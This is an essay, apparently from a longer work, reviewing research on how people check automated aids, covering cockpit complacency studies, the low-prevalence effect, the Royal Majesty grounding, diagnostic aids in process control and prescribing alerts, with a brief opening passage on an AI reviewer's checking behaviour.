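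When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked every line. This pattern fits the simple rule with a fixed cost better than the gradual logarithmic curve.

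Lijo also gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, but told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors. When it knew that the true rate was 30%, it caught all 12. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference, and it still missed seven. The reviewer acted sensibly given the false rate, because a full check wouldn't have been worthwhile if the rate had been 3%.

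The experiment provides very little evidence about the prediction that errors stay level as the aid improves. Nine lookups were enough to find every seeded error, so no errors got through at any error rate where the reviewer consistently checked. The experiment also can't show how people would behave, because people are rarely told how much a check or an error will count against them.

### Why the same aid helps some people and harms others

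The person who checks an output often bears only a small part of the loss when an error gets through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI without checking, or give it to an AI and check its output. The worker picks the option that is best for them, counting their own effort, and the employer gets the result.

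In the paper's main numerical example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the task fails rather than succeeds, the worker loses 14 units and the employer 26. One type of worker is poor at checking and spends 2 units of effort doing the task by hand, which also loses the employer 30% of that amount. Handing the task to the AI unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so this worker loses 1.4 units on average but saves 2. The worker therefore hands it over, even with an accurate view of the AI. The employer loses 2.6 units on average and saves only 0.6.

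Improving an AI can make the finished work less reliable. For a faster worker, who would spend only 1 unit of effort on the task, handing it to the original AI isn't worthwhile. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's expected loss from handing over the task falls to 0.7 units, which is less than the effort saved. The worker then hands it over, and the success rate of the finished work falls from 75% to 70%.

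Workers who are good at checking can gain a lot from the same system. A worker who caught 80% of the original AI's errors and redid those tasks by hand would produce finished work that was right 86% of the time, better than either the worker or the AI alone. A slow worker who checks well can therefore meet the employer's standard when a faster worker who checks badly does not.

A small improvement in a worker's ability to check can also backfire, because handing over the task may become worthwhile for the worker before it becomes worthwhile for the employer.

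Huang and colleagues emphasise that tiny differences in checking ability can lead to sharply different behaviour. This happens because their model makes the benefit of handing over work proportional to the share handed over, so a worker hands over either everything or nothing. When the model also includes a penalty that grows faster as the worker relies more on the AI, some workers hand over only part of their work and the switch becomes gradual. The conflict between worker and employer remains, and it seems to me the more important result.

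The paper also fits the model to data from a clinician reading chest X-rays, as an illustration rather than a test. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone matched them in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help matched them in 15. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on the one-case difference between 14 and 15, so it could easily be due to chance.

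*The verification divide*, an online teaching module, connects the model to a trial with hundreds of small-business owners in Kenya. With an AI adviser, owners who were already doing well increased their revenue and profit by around 15%, while those who were struggling did nearly 10% worse. The module also describes trials in customer service and programming in which less skilled or less experienced workers gained most. It suggests that weak performers do better when tasks are well defined and feedback is fast, which would make sense if mistakes are easier to notice in those jobs. But business success is only a rough guide to how well someone spots bad advice, and the stronger owners may have had more money or skill to act on good advice.

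## Noticing that a reliable system has failed

When an automated system silently stops working, nothing prompts the operator to check it, whereas a prescriber who sees an alert can decide whether to look it up. A glance at a gauge may be enough to tell whether the system is working, but the operator has to think of looking. In experiments since the early 1990s, people have often missed failures that were easy to check for.

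### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that monitored the engine for malfunctions. If the routine missed a malfunction, the participant could still see it on the gauges and respond. The routine caught about 88% of malfunctions throughout for one group and just over half throughout for another. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

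People detected 33% of the malfunctions that an automated routine missed when the routine's reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability alternated. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the engine to watch, they detected about 97% of malfunctions, so the gauges can't have been hard to read.

Reliability alone doesn't explain these results. The 33% average includes people whose routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Even if the other constant group had caught nothing, this group could have averaged at most about 66%, assuming equal group sizes. If people had decided how often to look based only on how often the routine failed, they should have watched the worse routine closely. Perhaps people become wary of a system when they notice it getting worse, but get used to one that is equally bad throughout. Reliability does seem to matter in some settings,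 however. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, although they measured whether people detected failures rather than how often they looked. The 97% detection rate is also an imperfect baseline, because those participants had no other tasks. A fairer comparison is with people who do all three tasks and monitor the engine without automation.

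Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made that comparison in 1996, in an experiment where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand. They were more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine did equally well in both periods.

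### The first failure

The first failure of a system that has always worked may be especially hard to notice, because people don't expect it. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. If it is real, people should notice later failures more easily, once they know the system can fail.

Some experiments have found this pattern and others have not. One reason may be that each participant can have only one first failure, so the estimates are imprecise. When people do better after the first failure, they may have become more watchful, or they may have learned what a failure looks like.

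A missed failure can't make people more watchful unless they find out about it later. In the 1993 experiments, people with a constant routine missed two thirds of its failures, even though they had many chances to see it fail over two hours.

### Looking and noticing

Professionals miss silent failures too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would have more freedom to choose their routes. The controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which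 may explain why they missed it.

A similar problem may occur in real control rooms. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied cases in Swedish airspace in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, even though the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that examining the tool's possible conflicts may leave controllers less time to search for conflicts on their own.

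These findings fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that people with several tasks give less attention to automation that seems to be working, and that this is partly a sensible choice. This explains why people monitor automation less well when they have other tasks and why they monitored it so well when they had none.

Putting gauges where people are already looking doesn't ensure that they notice failures. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the engine display on the display that participants used for steering, but participants still missed failures. They must have been looking at or very near the gauges without taking in the readings. Eye tracking can therefore identify when someone didn't look, but not whether someone who looked was paying attention.

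Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In other cases they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what the new mode would do to the aircraft.

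### When failures are rare

Even the better routine in the 1993 experiments missed about one malfunction in eight, whereas many real systems work for months or years between failures. If the attention account is right, people will monitor these systems even less, so detection could be worse than in the laboratory. But operators at work have more training and more to lose, and a real failure often has effects that somebody will eventually notice. This would be hard to test directly because, at realistic failure rates, participants would have to wait a very long time for a failure.

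The closest large body of evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined this effect, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real targets can be even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

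Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The effect didn't differ reliably between professionals and novices. The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

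The true average may be below 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

This kind of shift isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a searcher has a sensitivity of 3 and considers both kinds of error equally bad. When half of the images contain a target, the best criterion is 0 and the searcher misses about 7% of targets, the same as in the original experiment. When only 1% contain a target, β* rises from 1 to 99 by the formula given earlier, and the best criterion is about 1.5. The searcher should then miss about half of the targets, because catching more would cause too many false alarms. People actually missed fewer than this, 30%.

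The shift does harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with bombs and tumours. If catching a target mattered 99 times as much as passing a clear image, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would still be 0. The same applies to someone checking an automated aid, where the rare targets are the aid's errors.

### Lapses of attention in search

People also search less when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to answer that there is no target.

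Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that most of the low-prevalence effect comes from lapses of attention. They asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses.

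This supports the attention account, but mind wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mind wandering made people slower to answer that there was no target, whereas rare targets made them faster. Lapses in attention should also reduce sensitivity, because someone who isn't paying attention can't tell whether a target is there, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable reduction. Some reports of mind wandering may also be unreliable, since participants who suspected they had just made a mistake may have been more inclined to say their minds had wandered.

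People doing a visual search task have to give an answer about every image, while someone supervising an autopilot can go for hours without giving one. Rare failures might therefore be even easier to miss when supervising automation, but search experiments can't measure how much easier.

The effect has also been difficult to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one, which used short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

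In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread known targets throughout the task instead of presenting them in a single burst. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the first experiment, with 102 students, spreading the targets out worked about as well as a single burst, and neither method noticeably increased false alarms. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the known targets. Practice on one kind of error may therefore do little to help people catch another.

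### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot didn't detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted off course for more than 34 hours before anyone noticed.

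The receiver's warning was one second of chirps from a room behind the main console. After that, its only sign of the failure was two small abbreviations on its screen, "SOL" and "DR". The officers knew what these meant but didn't notice them when reading the coordinates alongside.

Two safeguards failed because they weren't independent of the GPS receiver. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. An alarm compared the position reported by the receiver with the autopilot's own estimate. Once the receiver had switched modes, both used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed and the alarm didn't sound.

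The officers had several better sources of evidence.

| Source | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The ship's true position | Officers treated it as a backup and made no deliberate cross-checks |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The crew had left it set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
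| Radar | Nantucket, on the 12-mile setting | The second officer used the 6-mile setting |
| Buoys | That the ship wasn't in the traffic lane | The chief officer apparently mistook one buoy for another, and the second officer falsely reported seeing the next |
| Lookouts | Red lights on Nantucket and discoloured water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports but took no action |

Comparing the GPS coordinates with those from the Loran-C was the quickest conclusive check and would have taken very little time. Two officers testified that they had compared them periodically, and the chief officer recalled a difference of only about a mile on the final afternoon. This is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers hadn't deliberately cross-checked the two systems, and suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have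 made this seem unnecessary. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise industry, the NTSB argued that the autopilot could have caught the discrepancy if its designers had made it compare the two positions and sound an alarm.

The accident resembles the simulator experiments, which the NTSB cited in its analysis, but poor training and the design of the equipment also contributed to it. One grounding can't show how often crews miss such failures, because when a crew notices a loose cable, there is no accident to investigate.

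Inattention explains the first day of the voyage better than the last few hours, when the officers were receiving evidence that something was wrong but interpreted it in light of the GPS. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected one, and felt no need to confirm which buoy it was. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

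## Checking a recommendation against instruments that show the truth

The officers of the Royal Majesty had to interpret buoys, radar echoes and lookouts' reports, all of which can mislead. Pilots of modern airliners usually have better evidence. Early pilots judged height and distance by eye. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that cockpit instruments are now almost perfectly accurate as long as they agree with one another. According to Mosier, most errors of judgment in these cockpits are failures to notice that one display doesn't fit with the rest.

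In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed in the mountains several miles short of Strasbourg airport. The pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33", but the autopilot was in a mode in which this meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The cockpit displays showed which mode was active.

In simulated cockpits and control rooms, people often make similar mistakes, even when they know that the instruments are right.

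### Students with accurate gauges

The students in Skitka's flight experiment used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. When their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into its red zone, they had to press the right button. A gauge stayed red for only ten seconds. Half of the 80 students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

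There were 100 events over about an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions six times, so it was 94% reliable for each kind of error. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could make both kinds of error but that the other instruments were always right. When she asked afterwards, they all remembered that the instruments were accurate.

Students with the aid still missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, and they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. For example, some knew to press a reset button when three gauges went red together, but pressed a different button because the aid recommended it. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six wrong instructions and one followed none.

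On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimating it doesn't explain these errors. They put its reliability at only about 81%, which implies a failure rate three times the true one. That belief gave them more reason to check than the true rate would have, and checking took only a glance.

Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. But Skitka asked for these estimates at the end, when students who had caught more of the aid's mistakes would naturally have reported more failures. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges also tended to make more errors.

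Despite all this, students did better overall with the aid than without it.

| | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka reports the top and bottom rows, and the middle row is the difference between them. Based on the middle row, students without the aid must have handled nearly all of those six events correctly, so the wrong instructions caused most of the commission errors that followed them.

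With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the others. At the same rates, an aid that failed on more than about 20% of events would do more harm than good. This figure is rough, since students might watch a worse aid more closely. Skitka also scored the unannounced events leniently, counting even a wrong response as noticing. And the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although in a real cockpit one missed failure could outweigh many small improvements.

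### Pilots with conflicting evidence

Professional pilots have made similar errors in simulators. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had pilots decide which of two engines to shut down in an emergency. Skitka describes a later version of the scenario, in which the automated monitoring indicated severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. With an electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a paper one.

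A quarter got it wrong even with the paper checklist, so the decision can't have been easy, and the electronic checklist accounts for at most 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate among those who used it. Mosier and colleagues concluded that pilots gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on what it shows about the aircraft instead of looking at the aircraft's own instruments. They had the same concern about pilots who carry out the steps from memory, so routine may be part of the problem, along with automation.

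Another simulator study, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), tested pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or announce. The study had no comparison group working without the automation, so it can't show whether the automation caused the misses. Skitka's group had assumed that automation caused such misses, and ran the experiment with students partly to test that assumption.

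The same pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire, and all of them shut the engine down. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds that the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, 67% recalled seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

Shutting down the engine is weak evidence of poor judgment. As with a stall warning, ignoring a true warning could be fatal, whereas an airliner can fly with one engine off. A pilot could therefore check all the other indicators, conclude that the warning was probably false, and still sensibly shut down the engine. But that pilot would have no reason to remember a sign that confirmed the warning, so the false memories suggest that many of the pilots either didn't look properly or saw what they expected to see.

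### Failing to look or discounting the evidence

Skitka asked 200 students to imagine that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, to find out whether people who make commission errors fail to look at the contrary evidence or discount it. In one scenario, the computer on a two-engine plane reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the first was normal and the second was failing. The students had to choose which engine to turn off, given different figures for how often the computer and the gauges were right. The other scenarios involved a car and a nuclear reactor.

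On average, the students didn't favour the computer in any of the three. In the plane, most followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator made commission errors because they hadn't looked at the gauges, not because they had discounted them.

The scenarios are fairly weak support for this. Skitka made sure every student understood both sources and knew exactly how reliable each was, and the students had no other tasks. These conditions make it easier to weigh evidence as well as to notice it. The averages also hide differences between students. In the plane scenario, some leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

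The car and reactor scenarios suggest another reason people follow bad advice. When one source recommended acting and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to choose action, sometimes even when the source recommending it was less reliable. They were especially likely to shut down the reactor when a real fault could have released radiation. In the simulator experiments, the aid's wrong instructions always recommended an action, while the gauges usually called for none. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting, which people might also show when advised by a colleague.

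### What operators look at before accepting a diagnosis

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied the same question by recording which evidence people looked at. Their participants operated AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system runs on its own until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. Then an alarm sounds, an automated aid displays a diagnosis, and the operator has to order the right repair. The operator also has to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears about twice a minute.

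The readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could see which ones each person had opened. They had worked out in advance which readings were needed to be sure of each diagnosis. This gave them a standard for how much people should check, an idea they credit to Moray and Inagaki.

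In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand. Fourteen then continued without an aid, while the other 42 each used one of three versions of the aid that did different amounts of the repair work. The researchers warned the students that the aid wasn't perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

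After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis and 24 (57%) detected the error. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 (93%) diagnosed the same fault correctly. The difference of 36 percentage points is close to the 38 points that Skitka found for unannounced events.

The aid also had similar benefits to the one in Skitka's experiment. When it was right, students who had it got nearly every diagnosis right, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. On these figures, too, people would do better without the aid only if it were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. However, that estimate depends on just one wrong diagnosis from the aid per student.

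Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had left at least one of those readings unopened.

The time these 11 spent on the readings suggests that they missed the contradiction, rather than noticing it and trusting the aid anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual, though they would probably have hesitated if they had noticed a conflict. Manzey and colleagues therefore suggest that these students kept opening the readings out of routine but no longer paid enough attention to take them in. This resembles the study by Duley and colleagues, in which participants missed engine failures displayed right where they were steering.

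The timing doesn't prove this. People linger on a reading once they have noticed a conflict, so the extra time shows who noticed but not why the others didn't. Some may have read the number correctly but misremembered what it meant. One of the 14 students without an aid also got this fault wrong, and at that rate about three of the 42 with an aid would have got it wrong even if they had ignored the aid.

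Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the idea more directly in *Misuse of automation* (2010). In a simulation, 88 students received a wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

| Reason for accepting the wrong diagnosis | How the researchers identified it | 2012 comparison of aids (18 errors) | Experiment with 88 students (11 errors) |
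|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | The student hadn't opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | The student had opened them all but couldn't report correctly what they showed | 11, including any who discounted the evidence | 4 |
| Discounting | The student had opened them all and reported the contradiction, but accepted the diagnosis anyway | Not measured separately | 1 |

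Three of the four students who looked at the instruments but did not register what they showed said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much lower, but it would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

Like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire, these students may have seen what they expected, or their memories may have changed to fit the decision they had just made. The one student who knew about the contradiction couldn't give a clear reason for ignoring it.

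Four people are too few to show how common it is to look at readings without taking them in, but their cases and the timing evidence make this a plausible explanation for a good share of the errors. People seem to have rarely discounted the readings deliberately. Making the readings easier to open wouldn't have helped people who had already opened them all. They might have done better with a display that compared the readings with the diagnosis and marked any conflict.

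Incomplete checking mattered more in an earlier experiment. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), found that 74% of 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and that about 80% of those who accepted it had skipped part of the check. They had already been checking less while the aid was working properly. During the nine faults used to measure their checking, they opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis.

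The share of people who accepted the first wrong diagnosis they met varied even within one simulation. It was 74% in this experiment, 43% in the 2012 comparison and 20% in the experiment with 88 students. Those students had an extra practice session and had to pass a practical test before taking part, which may account for some of the difference.

The 2012 comparison also provides some of the evidence on verification complexity that Lyell and Coiera's review lacked, because the same people checked easy and hard diagnoses in the same task. They opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when two were enough, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. When they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded, they completed 91.1% of the steps. With these hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the repairs itself skipped more steps than the other students, and most of the steps they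 skipped were adjustments.

These differences are in the direction Lyell and Coiera would expect, but they are small. They are differences in how much people checked, and the aid made too few mistakes to show whether people miss more errors when checking is harder.

### Experiencing the aid's failures

Bahner and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to compare a warning about failures with direct experience of them. They told all students that the aid could fail. During training, half the students also worked with an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure through feedback that they knew about both misses.

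In the test that followed, the aid again raised no alarm for two faults. Only 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms in training overlooked the first fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been told that failures were possible. For the second fault, the figures were 18% and 22%. Missing the first fault seems to have made the students who had only been told about failures more watchful, as training had done for the others. They presumably discovered their mistake when the fault became too serious to overlook. This supports the idea of a first-failure effect, at least where people find out that they have missed something. The groups were very small, but the difference on the first fault was too large to put down to chance.

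The same training didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Both groups checked about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and they accepted the wrong one about equally often. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse in 2006. When their training included wrong diagnoses, students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

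People can reasonably treat an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, since a fault in one may have nothing to do with the other. But a training programme then has to include every kind of failure that operators are supposed to catch. The probe experiments in visual search also suggest this, because practice with one kind of target did little to help people find another.

In the experiment with 88 students, half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Two of the 44 who had seen the early error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so seeing the early error probably helped students catch the later one, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It made no clear difference whether the aid had given five or 20 correct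 diagnoses before the final one, although one might expect people to become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses.

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the students in the longer sessions how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking didn't decline as trust returned. Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and the researchers didn't detect that they took any longer to do so. How much people say they trust an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

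These sessions lasted two hours, but a control room may go months between failures. Operators there would have far more time to return to old habits, and nobody has shown that a single bad experience would keep them checking for that long.

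## Checking prescribing alerts against a drug reference

The students running the simulated life-support system could check a diagnosis against readings from the faulty equipment. For known dangers, a prescriber can check a drug alert just as conclusively in a minute or two by comparing the medicine's entry in a drug reference with what is known about the patient.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues tested how well 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree used a drug reference. For each of nine fictional hospital cases, each student received a list of medicines to prescribe from in simulated prescribing software. One medicine in each case was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal and five as serious.

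In three of the cases, the software was switched off, and the students knew this. In another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the last three, it did not warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one, so a student could make both an omission error and a commission error in the same case.

Students could open the reference with one click, including from inside each alert, and had no time limit. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check the alerts, and that the reference was right if the two disagreed. In fact, the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them.

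Short cases had three medicines and six pieces of information in total, such as test results, allergies and the medicines themselves. Long cases had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, short cases | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, long cases | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
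| Left out the safe medicine, short cases | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out the safe medicine, long cases | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, even though they could have looked up every one. Some also overrode correct alerts, giving reasons such as "patient usual dose". Having a quick and conclusive check available therefore did not guarantee a good result, with or without automation.

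Students missed more dangerous medicines when a warning was missing than they obeyed false alerts. This fits the expectation that missing warnings are harder to catch, but in the cases shown here the difference could be due to chance. Compared with having no alerts, false alerts increased errors more than missing ones did. In short cases, false alerts raised the share of students who left out a safe medicine by 66 percentage points, while missing alerts raised the share who prescribed a dangerous one by 33 points. One reason is that students without alerts rarely left out the safe medicine but already missed many of the dangerous ones.

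Leaving out a medicine may also have felt like the cautious choice, as shutting down an engine did for the pilots who received a false fire warning. But it isn't always cautious, because the patient may need the medicine.

Correct alerts helped so much that even fairly unreliable software could be worth having. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these rates imply that the alerts would do more harm than good only when the software failed in both ways at once in more than about 27% of short cases or 35% of long ones. This assumes that students would respond to each alert the same way however often the software failed.

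### Longer lists of medicines

Lyell and Coiera's review had linked automation bias to the mental work of checking, which suggests that incorrect alerts would lead to more errors in long cases. Students made slightly fewer of both kinds of error in long cases than in short ones, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The results are hard to reconcile with a true increase of more than about seven percentage points.

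Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long and short cases weren't different enough, since students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines in each. This is plausible, but students did find the long cases more demanding, and without alerts they were more likely to leave out a safe medicine in those cases.

The students also may not have gone through the list systematically. If they looked up only the medicines that seemed worrying, five more harmless ones would have added little work. And a false alert points to a single medicine, however long the list is.

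The result is evidence against the idea that people follow automation more when they have more items to check. It is much weaker evidence about verifiability in general, because the researchers varied the number of items, not how conclusive each check was. The same reference settled the question in both kinds of case. An experiment on conclusiveness would have to compare medicines that the reference clearly rules out with ones for which the evidence is mixed.

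### What the students looked up

The software recorded which drug reference entries students opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records for the short and long cases in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. Students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of cases. Of the 120 students, 34 opened at least one entry in every case and 11 never opened any.

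Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the software gave incorrect alerts than when it gave none. When students opened any entries, they spent an average of 34% of their time reading them with no alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Because every student worked under all three conditions, the alerts probably caused the drop in checking.

When the software gave incorrect alerts or none, students who opened the right entry in the drug reference made fewer errors, although in short cases without alerts the difference could have been due to chance. When the alerts were correct, opening the entry made no clear difference, presumably because students could already see the danger in the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reduced checking caused the additional errors. They may be right, but students who suspected a medicine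 would have been more likely to look it up, and some of them would have decided against prescribing it even without looking.

Many students opened the right entry and still got the answer wrong. When the software failed to warn them, 46% of those who had opened the entry for the dangerous medicine prescribed it anyway. About 46% of those who looked up the medicine named in a false alert still did not prescribe it.

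These errors resemble those of the students who opened every reading in the life-support simulation without noticing that the diagnosis was wrong. But among students who received no alerts and opened the right entry, 35% also prescribed the dangerous medicine. Automation may therefore have had little to do with most of the failures after a lookup. A student can read the correct entry and overlook the relevant warning, or fail to connect it with the patient's history.

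When these students looked up a medicine, d, the chance that a check reveals an error, was about 0.65 without alerts and 0.54 when the software had missed the danger. Both figures are much lower than expected for a conclusive check, which would seem to put d close to one. They are approximate because students chose what to look up.

Students read the reference less thoroughly in long cases. They spent about 34% of their time on it in short cases, which took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds, and about 20% in long cases, which took 5 minutes 25 seconds. That is roughly 55 seconds of reading for a list of three medicines and 63 seconds for a list of eight.

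Perhaps this didn't lead to more errors because students mainly cut back on reading about the harmless medicines. They opened the entry for the dangerous one about equally often in short and long cases. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest instead that even the short cases were complex enough to produce automation bias, and that adding information made little further difference.

### Cognitive load and missed errors

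The same three researchers also used the experiment to test whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. Students who missed dangerous medicines experienced lower load than those who caught them. There was no such difference for false alerts.

If students had missed errors because they were overloaded, we would expect the opposite. The result fits better with the idea that people save effort where they can. A student who compares each medicine with the patient's history works harder than one who trusts the software and looks nothing up, but is more likely to find the error.

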